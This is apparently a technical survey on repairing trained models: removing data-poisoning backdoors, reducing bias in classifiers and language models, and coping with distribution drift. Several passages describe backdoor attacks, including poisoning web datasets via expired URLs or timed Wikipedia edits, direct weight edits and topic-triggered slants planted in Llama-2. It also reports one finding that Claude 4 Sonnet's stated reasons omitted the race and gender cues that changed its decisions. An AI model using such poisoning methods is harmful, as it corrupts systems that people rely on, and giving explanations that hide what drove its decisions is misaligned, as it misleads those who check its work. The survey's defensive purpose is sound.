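CodeTracer finds only the poison behind the reported flaw. In one experiment, the data contained four attacks and CodeTracer correctly identified the one responsible. That is what an investigator needs, but the other three attacks remain in the data. The method also relies on honest reports. An attacker could invent a harmful completion to get good files removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports first.

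### How much leftover poison is too much?

Suppose a filter misses 3% of the poisoned files. If there were 5,000 of them, 150 are still in the data. Whether a backdoor takes hold often depends on the number of poisoned files rather than their share of the training data. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant one and 100 were not, so nobody can say in advance whether 150 would be. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to miss less than 2% of the poisoned files, or less than 0.2% if the attacker had planted 50,000.

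Fine-tuning can implant a backdoor with even less poisoned data. In the CodeTracer experiments, 20 poisoned files produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 35% to 89%. A 3% miss rate leaves less than one of those 20 files on average, so the low ASR after removal is no evidence that a model would be safe with the 150 files that the same rate would leave out of 5,000. At its default setting, CodeTracer couldn't reach a 3% miss rate on 5,000 files from a single report, because it reads only 500 candidates. The developer would have to raise that limit or repeat the search.

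In the HARVEY experiments on ResNet-18, HARVEY missed poisoned images from the WaNet attack most often. About 73 stayed in the data, but the attack success rate was only 1.22%. D-ST, an older filter in the same comparison, missed about 70 images from the Blend attack, and the attack success rate was 55.48%. The comparison isn't clean, because the attacks differ and D-ST also uses the images it rejects in part of its training. Still, the miss rate is not a good measure of safety.

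After filtering the data, it is much safer to start again from clean weights than to continue training the old model. A few poisoned images were enough to revive backdoors in purified image classifiers, though the same images taught a never-poisoned model almost nothing. A developer who continues training the old model risks reviving its backdoor in the same way if the filter has missed 150 poisoned files. If the investigation has revealed the trigger, the developer should then test the new model with it and compare the result with that of a model never trained on the poisoned data.

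There is also a way to retrain that tolerates leftover poison. NIST describes defences that split the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. The models then vote. Since each poisoned file is in only one part, it can corrupt only one model, and $r$ leftover files can change at most $r$ votes. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the result is certain to stand if

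$$v_1-v_2>2r$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winning answer and the runner-up.

A large lender could train 1,000 small models on separate parts of its records, 150 of which are poisoned, and decide each application by majority vote. Each poisoned record affects only one model, so the poison can flip at most 150 votes and change the lead by at most 300. If 700 models reject an application and 300 approve it, the lead is 400 and the poison can't have decided the outcome. If the vote is 600 to 400, it could have. This is one of the few cases in which an operator can rule out a backdoor's effect on a particular decision without finding the trigger, provided that no more than 150 records are poisoned. The drawback is that each model learns from a thousandth of the data, which may be tolerable for loans but is unworkable for a large language model.

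### Checksums and trusted copies

The value of a rollback depends on the copy of the model it restores. The usual way to check a copy is with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the copy's hash matches the one recorded after training, nobody has altered the model since.

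Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos has shown that someone with access to a model's files can plant a backdoor by editing a few weights directly, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Comparing the model's hash with one taken before the edit would reveal the change, and comparing its weights with the originals would show where it is.

Neither check can find poison that was there from the start. The bank's loan model already had its backdoor when it was delivered, so the bank's copy matches the firm's original exactly. Fine-tuning legitimately changes many weights at once, so comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model doesn't show which changes are malicious. The developer therefore needs a new hash for every version, recorded as soon as training ends and kept where an intruder can't replace it along with the model.

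NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes how attackers can poison large public collections of training data. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy addresses that have expired and put new content there. Controlling enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Storing a hash of each original image defeats this attack, because the replacement's hash won't match.

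The other method targets Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. By one estimate, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages shortly before they are copied. A hash can't detect this because the poison is already in the official copy. The agencies suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them. For text collected from the open web, which often has no trusted original, they suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many separate sites.

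### Official guidance

The agencies published this advice in May 2025, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of it is about prevention. Developers should keep a signed record of every change to their data, and entries in that record should never be deleted or altered. They should clean the data before every training or fine-tuning run. If the database fails its certificate check, they should abort the run and audit the database. The signed record would also help after an attack, because it can show which models used the bad data and which copies predate it.

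NSA and its partners also urge buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. This is a fairly weak assurance, because a supplier could honestly sign it for a model with an undiscovered backdoor, and a dishonest supplier could sign it falsely. The agencies call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor".

Later pretraining experiments weaken the case for countering planted false information by adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, a method suggested for cases where those examples are few. In the experiments, extra clean text did little to prevent backdoors.

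NIST's voluntary guidelines, finalised in 2025, list pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as possible steps after detecting a backdoor, but don't rank them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on their training data or on the pretrained components they use. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would probably cover the bank's model if it were used in the EU. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law that took effect that month had postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A provider that finds a backdoor after those dates will have to deal with it, but Article 15 doesn't specify whether to repair or replace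 the model.

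## Can bias be removed from a trained model?

Developers can reduce many measured biases in a trained model, sometimes to almost nothing, but a bias that disappears from one test often appears in another. It can return when prompts are more realistic or when they signal group membership indirectly, such as through dialect. No model would seem unbiased to everybody, because common definitions of fairness conflict when groups differ in how often the predicted event happens.

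### Where a developer can intervene

Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 past applicants. Its loan officers approved 60 of the 200 from one district (30%) and 480 of the 800 from elsewhere (60%). The bank wants a model that doesn't repeat this difference, and it can change the data, the training, the model's internal representations or the final decisions.

Reweighting changes the data. Each record from group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

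$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Reweighting gives each record a weight equal to the share of the data that records with the same group and outcome would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share they actually make up. An approval from the district counts 1.8 times and a rejection there about 0.66 times, while for everyone else an approval counts 0.9 times and a rejection 1.15 times. After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 54%. The bank then has to retrain the model. If part of the original difference was justified, reweighting removes that part too.

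During training, the developer can add a penalty to the loss that grows with the gap between groups. Another option is an adversary, a second network that tries to guess each applicant's group from the main model's internal representation. The main model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}}$$

so it does best when it predicts repayment well and the adversary guesses badly. The result depends on the adversary, because a stronger one might still find the group.

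Concept erasure edits a trained model's representations so that information about group membership can no longer be read from them. For language models, developers also use preference training, which can correct only the biases that affect human raters' choices between answers.

Finally, the bank can keep the model unchanged and set a different cut-off score for each group. This closes the chosen gap almost exactly, but the bias stays in the model. The bank also has to know each applicant's group and treat people with equal scores differently, which the law may forbid.

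### Word vectors that kept their gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that debiasing can be superficial. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from text. For example, one popular set completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

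Earlier researchers had defined the gender bias of a word $w$ as its projection on a gender direction:

$$\text{bias}(w)=\vec w\cdot(\vec{he}-\vec{she})$$

One debiasing method sets this projection to zero for all words except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Another trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which the user can then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by this measure.

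Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original male bias and the 500 with the strongest original female bias, and had an algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The algorithm was given no gender labels, yet its clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second. The researchers also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original gender association of 88.9% of the test words with the first method and 96.5% with the second, compared with over 98% before debiasing.

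The methods had suppressed the bias on one measure without removing it. They had moved each word relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changed its distance from other words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A hiring model that learned to mark down one of these words could easily extend the penalty to the others.

### What LEACE guarantees

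The clustering algorithm separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so even a very simple reader could still recover gender from the debiased vectors. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, least-squares concept erasure, that provably closes this gap. Let $X$ be the vector that represents an input and $Z$ the group it belongs to. Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

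- No linear classifier can use $X$ to predict $Z$ better than a constant guess.
- For every convex loss, a constant guess does as well as the best linear predictor.
- The average of $X$ is the same in every group.
- No coordinate of $X$ has any covariance with $Z$.
- Every linear classifier gives all groups the same average score.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The proof that equal averages are enough takes one step. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality gives

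$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+AX,\,Z)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big]$$

where $b$ and $A$ are the classifier's weights. If all the group averages equal $\mathbb{E}[X]$, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear classifier can do better.

Many edits would make the averages equal, including replacing every vector with zeros. LEACE is the linear edit (with a constant shift) that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance:

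$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

Here $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the group, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The method subtracts the result from the original vector.

With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

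$$r(x)=x-\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $d$ the difference between the two group averages. Every vector moves along $d$, but how far it moves also depends on its other coordinates.

Suppose the loan model represents each of four applicants with two numbers. The first number averages 5 in the district and 1 elsewhere, and the second averages 2 in both groups. A simple edit would set the first number to its overall average of 3 for every applicant.

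| Applicant | Before | Simple edit | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| District, first | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| District, second | (6, 3) | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Elsewhere, first | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Elsewhere, second | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |

Both edits make the group averages equal. But within each group, applicants with a higher second number also have a higher first number, and only LEACE keeps this pattern. In effect, LEACE replaces the first number with the best linear estimate from the second. Its mean squared change is 4, compared with 5 for the simple edit.

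Many methods for steering language models erase a concept by deleting one direction from the model's activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, in which the data has an average of zero and is whitened. On other data, deleting a direction changes the activations more than necessary or leaves some of the concept readable.

### What LEACE does not guarantee

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one coordinate is −2 or 2 for people from the district and always 0 for everyone else. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it. Squaring the coordinate, however, identifies the district every time, and a neural network can easily learn to do this. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they know in detail how the data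 arose. In the worst case, the information could be present in encrypted form.

The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the edit. A developer who trains a linear classifier on that same data to look for leftover bias will find none. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the edit guarantees this result, so it provides no evidence about new data.

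Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using a classifier that guesses each person's profession from vectors produced by BERT, an older language model. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier correctly recognised the profession of the women and men in it, then combined the differences into a single gap. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%.

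They then refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors. Its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The gap widened because the new classifier used the remaining information in the vectors differently, not because linear information about gender had returned. An organisation that erases a concept and later retrains the part of the model that makes the decisions therefore has to measure the bias again.

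This doesn't contradict the theorem, because equal averages over all women and all men don't imply equal averages among surgeons or among nurses.

### Two kinds of erasure that exclude each other

He and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable in most cases of interest. Their main example is a hospital that shares numerical descriptions of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, and tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung. Global erasure makes the average description the same for patients with and without a tube. Conditional erasure does this separately for patients with a collapsed lung and for patients without one.

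The conflict between them takes only a few lines to derive. Conditional erasure leaves one average description for patients without the diagnosis, $m_0$, and one for patients with it, $m_1$, regardless of tubes. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with the diagnosis among those who had a tube, and $\pi_0$ the share among those who did not. The average descriptions of these two groups then differ by

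$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Global erasure requires this difference to be zero. So either the diagnosis is equally common in both groups, or $m_1=m_0$ and a linear reader can no longer detect the diagnosis. Likewise, if district and repayment are related, the bank can't hide the district both overall and among people with the same repayment record without losing the linear signal about repayment.

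He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. On all four models, the erased attribute could still be detected among people with the same task label. The results of an overall test and a conditional test differed more when the two attributes were more strongly related. On the X-rays, a conditional version of LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that the ordinary version had lost. By design, the conditional version doesn't hide information about a tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis.

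### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

A similar conflict affects decisions. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that links four quantities for any yes-or-no prediction:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Suppose the bank's model predicts which applicants will default, and the bank refuses them. The base rate $p$ is the share of applicants who would default. Precision, or PPV, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters the model fails to flag. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of reliable payers the bank refuses.

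Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the model has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulters refused | 350 | 210 |
| Reliable payers refused | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 350 of 500 = 70% | 210 of 300 = 70% |
| Miss rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 300 = 30% |
| False-positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 ≈ 13% |

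Refused applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a reliable payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be turned down. No debiasing method can close this gap while keeping the other two quantities equal, because the gap follows mathematically from the groups' different default rates. Human loan officers would face the same limit. It disappears only if both groups default at the same rate or the model never refuses a reliable payer.

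One reply is that the bank can choose the criterion that fits the harm instead of satisfying all of them. If the worst harm is refusing people who would have repaid, it should equalise the false-positive rate. It could set that rate to 30% in both groups and keep the miss rate at 30%. It would then refuse 210 reliable payers in group B along with the 210 defaulters, so precision there would fall to 50%. For a disease test, missing a case may be the worse harm, so it would make more sense for a hospital to equalise the miss rate.

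This reply gives removal a clear meaning in each application, and a developer who names the criterion in advance can't later pick whichever one the model passes. But harms often fall on different people. The bank loses money on defaulters and applicants suffer from wrongful refusals, so someone still has to decide whose loss matters more. The base rates may also be wrong. The bank observes repayment only among people it lent to, so past discrimination can distort the figures it uses to check for fairness, and retraining the model on the bank's own decisions can reinforce the error.

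### Hiring bias that returns in realistic prompts

Even with an agreed criterion for bias, the result depends on the test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs of IT workers and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only details that signal race or gender, such as the name, and compared interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In simple prompts like those in earlier research, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

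The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks added ordinary details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion weights, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the description from Meta's careers page. Across all models and contexts, bias reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

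Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signs of race or gender changed, and none of its written explanations mentioned race or gender.

They then edited the activations of four open models. They couldn't easily use LEACE, which needs group labels for individual tokens. Instead they took prompts that differed in race or gender, computed the difference between the two average activations at each layer, scaled each coordinate by its usual variation and normalised the result to a direction $u$ of length one. The target $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model runs, the edit moves every activation $v$ to the midpoint for both race and gender:

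$$v'=v-\sum_{k\in\{\text{race, gender}\}}\big(u_k^{\top}v-b_k\big)\,u_k$$

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, not from the CVs used in the tests, so the edit carried over to a new type of text. In tests where no name revealed the candidate's race, it also largely removed the models' preference for CVs that mentioned an alumni group of a historically Black college.

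This is stronger evidence than a result on a single set of prompts, but it is still evidence of suppression rather than removal. The edit works while the model runs, so the bias returns if someone uses the same weights without it. The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. A few sentences about a company were enough to defeat the anti-bias instructions, so an employer would need to repeat the test with its own prompts.

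### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Names and dialect can have opposite effects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested language models on statements in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, *Nature*, 2024). A model might read "I be so happy when I wake up" or "I am so happy when I wake up" and then rate the speaker. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners judge recordings of people speaking in different dialects.

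The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* covers 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

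Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt mentioned race, the average rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the use of African American English indicated race, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. For example, GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with "brilliant" when the prompt mentioned race, but it associated speakers of African American English with "lazy".

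This compares only one pair of models, which may differ in more than preference training, but larger models also showed less overt and more covert prejudice than smaller ones. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers and raters know to look for overt racism but rarely recognise prejudice against a dialect. Preference training may even work against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often score standard English higher than texts in African American English.

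Newer models show the same prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports tests of 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, with statistically significant differences for every model. All 19 also rated the writers as less employable, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. The consistency across developers makes it unlikely that one company's training method is the cause. The study was published in March 2026 and doesn't cover models released since then.

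Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found covert dialect bias in models' judgments about housing, involving Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin as well as African American English. They attribute it partly to race and partly to the prestige of each variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model directly compares texts in two dialects. A model that ranks job applicants against each other could therefore show more bias than tests on one application at a time suggest.

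An auditor who only swaps the names on CVs could conclude that a model slightly favours Black applicants, even if the same model marks down an applicant whose cover letter contains features of the dialect. It is not known whether the edit by Karvonen and Marks would also remove bias against the dialect. There is some reason for optimism, because the directions they derived from explicit signs of race also worked when an applicant's college signalled race.

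### Bias planted through a backdoor

All of these biases came from ordinary training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied bias that a model builder adds deliberately to make a model hostile or friendly to a topic. The topics were abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden, and the target was Llama-2-7B, an older open model. In some attacks the trigger was the topic itself, while in others it was one or more particular words added to a question about the topic.

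When the trigger is a topic, the attacker doesn't need access to the prompt, because ordinary users activate the backdoor whenever they ask about the subject. A scanner has no fixed string to find, and a defender can't simply insert the trigger into unrelated prompts and train the model to ignore it. The planted response is also a slant rather than a fixed sentence, so an attack success rate describes it poorly. But a topic is much easier to guess than a secret code word, and anyone who suspects a slant can ask about the topic and compare the answers with another model's.

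Das and colleagues had another language model rate the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. The table shows average scores for attacks meant to make the answers negative, before and after two defences, CROW (which fine-tunes the suspect model) and CleanGen (which works during generation). It also shows the model's accuracy after CROW on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original model's accuracy on MMLU was 46%.

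| How the attacker planted the slant | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | MMLU after CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written by GPT-4 | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Same, with the slant added to a normal answer | Topic | 0.48 | 0.44 | 33% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own answers | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 32% | 0.14 |
| Preference training on the model's own answers | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 |
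| Several trigger words together | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Trigger words with altered embeddings | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 38% | 0.13 |

CROW did almost nothing against the bias when GPT-4 had helped to write the slanted answers, and in one version of the Biden attack the score rose from 0.45 to 0.67. Das and colleagues had expected topic triggers to be harder to remove than word triggers because their effects might be spread more widely through the model. But the trigger can't be the whole explanation, because when the attacker fine-tuned the model only on its own slanted answers, CROW cut the score from 0.44 to 0.13 for Biden and from 0.58 to 0.10 for OpenAI. The source of the poisoned answers may matter more than the trigger.

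CleanGen returned the scores almost to normal without lowering MMLU accuracy. However, it used an ideal reference model, the same Llama model before the attack. A user who downloads a model from a dishonest builder may not have a clean version, especially if the builder trained the model from scratch. CleanGen also requires running two models at once and leaves the slant in the weights.

Attempts to give the model a favourable slant barely worked, probably because the original model was already quite positive about all three topics. The lowest average for any method was 0.11, where lower scores are more positive. Trying to remove the slant could even do harm. After the attack with several trigger words, CROW raised the average from 0.11 to 0.14, slightly more negative than the original model. Preference training had not made the model friendlier at all, and CROW raised its average from 0.15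 to 0.19. These scores measure only tone, and an answer can be critical without being unfair.

The removal of planted bias can be easier to check than the removal of learned bias, which usually lacks a clean control. If the model from before the attack is available, a defender could use it as the control in a retuning test to see whether the bias is gone.

### Side effects on accuracy and on other groups

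Removing bias can lower a model's general ability, by an amount that varies widely between models. The edit by Karvonen and Marks lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.10 points on Mistral Small and 0.48 on Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.11 points on Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 on Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version, which set the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings that had shown no bias, the midpoint edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

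The loss in task performance from LEACE depends largely on how closely the erased attribute is related to the task. He and colleagues derived a formula that approximately predicts this loss from statistics of the unedited data, and its predictions followed the measured losses across the celebrity photographs. A developer can therefore estimate the loss before making the edit.

Repairs aimed at other faults can also create or worsen a bias. If the clean examples used for fine-pruning include few people from a minority, neurons that matter mainly for that group will look inactive, and the defender will delete those neurons. Adversarial training requires the model to give the same answer throughout a region around each example. Where the regions of two classes overlap, the model has to get some cases wrong, and these errors can fall on a small group because its cases have little influence on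 the average loss.

Overall accuracy can easily hide such damage. If a repair lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% for a group that makes up 5% of the bank's customers and changes nothing for the others, overall accuracy falls by one point, which is at the low end of the usual drop from purifying an image classifier. Measuring each group separately would reveal the damage, but a clean set of 2,500 examples would contain only about 125 from this group. With so few examples, an accuracy of around 80% could be measured only to within about seven points either way.

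## Can a model be hardened against a changing world?

Developers can prepare a model for inputs that will become more common after release if they already have labelled examples. They usually can't prepare it for a change in the correct answers, because the new answers don't exist yet at the time of hardening. In large comparisons, training methods designed for a changing world have mostly done little better than plain training. Operators therefore depend on monitoring and retraining, and retraining can introduce new poisoned data and new bias.

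### Data drift and concept drift in a fraud model

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct answer and $P_t$ the probabilities at time $t$. The mix of cases that a model meets is

$$P_t(x,y)=P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)$$

In these terms, data drift is a change in $P(x)$, and concept drift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each answer given the input. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the product $P(x)P(y\mid x)$.

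Suppose a bank handles 10,000 card payments a day. Its model lets domestic payments through and sends foreign online payments to investigators, who recognise every fraud they look at.

| | Foreign payments | Fraud among them | Domestic payments | Fraud among them | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) | 50 of 95 |
| After data drift | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 6,000 | 30 (0.5%) | 200 of 230 |
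| After concept drift | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 10 of 370 |

After the data drift, the investigators have four times as much work, but foreign payments are still the right ones to check. If the bank had expected this change, it could have prepared the model by giving each foreign payment in the old data a weight of four and each domestic payment a weight of two thirds during training. This works only if the old data contains enough foreign payments to learn from.

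After the concept drift, the mix of payments is the same as at training, yet the model misses 97% of the fraud. More of the old data would not have helped, because 99.5% of the domestic payments in it were honest. The bank could have guessed that criminals would switch to domestic payments and trained the model to flag them, but a fixed model has to give identical payments the same answer in both years, so that model would have been wrong until the switch.

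Some changes are predictable. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) doesn't count these as drift, and gives the example of summers being hotter than winters. If fraud rises every December, a bank can include the date as an input to its fraud model.

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites research reporting that real data often departs from the convenient case in which only $P(x)$ changes. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat ten years later, but *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in $P(y\mid x)$ as common in tables of records, because the tables lack some variables. For instance, the bank's table might not show that thieves have stolen a supermarket's card numbers, which would explain why ordinary supermarket payments had become risky.

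### Training for the worst case

The simplest way to prepare a model for change is to vary its training data. For images, developers crop, flip and recolour the pictures so that the model can't rely on framing or colour. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features. It helps if the removed features are the ones that will change, but the developer has to guess which those are.

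Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes the guess explicit. Plain training minimises the average loss on the training data. DRO minimises the loss under the worst distribution $Q$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

A common choice for $\mathcal{U}$ is every distribution within a radius $r$ of the training data. Researchers often measure this radius by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If $r$ is too small, the future distribution lies outside the set and the model has no protection against it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) explains that the model becomes overcautious if $r$ is too large.

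Group DRO uses a simpler set, which contains all mixtures of known groups such as countries, hospitals or years. The worst mixture is always the single worst group. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy example with two models. The first has an error of 0.3 in every group, while the second has no errors in half of the groups and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Plain training picks the second model because its average error is lower (0.25 against 0.3), while group DRO picks the first because its worst error is lower (0.3 against 0.5).

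If the bank used foreign and domestic payments as its groups, the set would contain the data drift in the table, along with every other mix of the two. It would not contain the concept drift, because domestic payments are 0.5% fraudulent in every mix. A Wasserstein set with a large enough radius could include the new fraud pattern, but it would also include many patterns that never occur. To be safe against all of them, the model might have to send nearly every payment to the investigators.

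DRO can work well when the data changes in ways similar to those covered by the chosen set. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), DRO had about 10% to 11% lower quadratic loss than plain training when both were tested on deliberately perturbed data. This test probably favours DRO, because Wasserstein sets are best at describing small perturbations.

### Comparisons with plain training

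Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for methods meant to work in unfamiliar conditions. It has seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and holds out one domain at a time for testing. They trained 45,900 networks and found that plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, group DRO 65.5% and the best of the eight alternatives 67.2%.

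One of the collections, Colored MNIST, comes close to concept drift because the link between image and label differs between domains. All nine methods averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% accuracy on it, which is about chance. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with a stable link to the label, reached 70.2%, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled data from the hidden domain, which a developer preparing for future changes doesn't have.

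DomainBed changes the style of the pictures rather than the date. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for hospital deaths, where it shows AUC multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training period | Later years, plain training | Later years, group DRO | Later years, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
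| Sex of a pupil in a yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 84.3 (averaging weights) |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 54.1 (plain training) |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 66.4 (continual learning) |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 78.0 (matching features) |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 71.2 (blending examples) |
| Subject of a research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 50.4 (continual learning) |

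Group DRO did worse than plain training on five of the six tasks. Its lead on the sixth is uncertain, because the plain-training score had a standard deviation of about nine points across runs. The best method also varied by task, and a developer can't know in advance which it will be. The drops in accuracy don't show how common drift is, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which performance fell over time.

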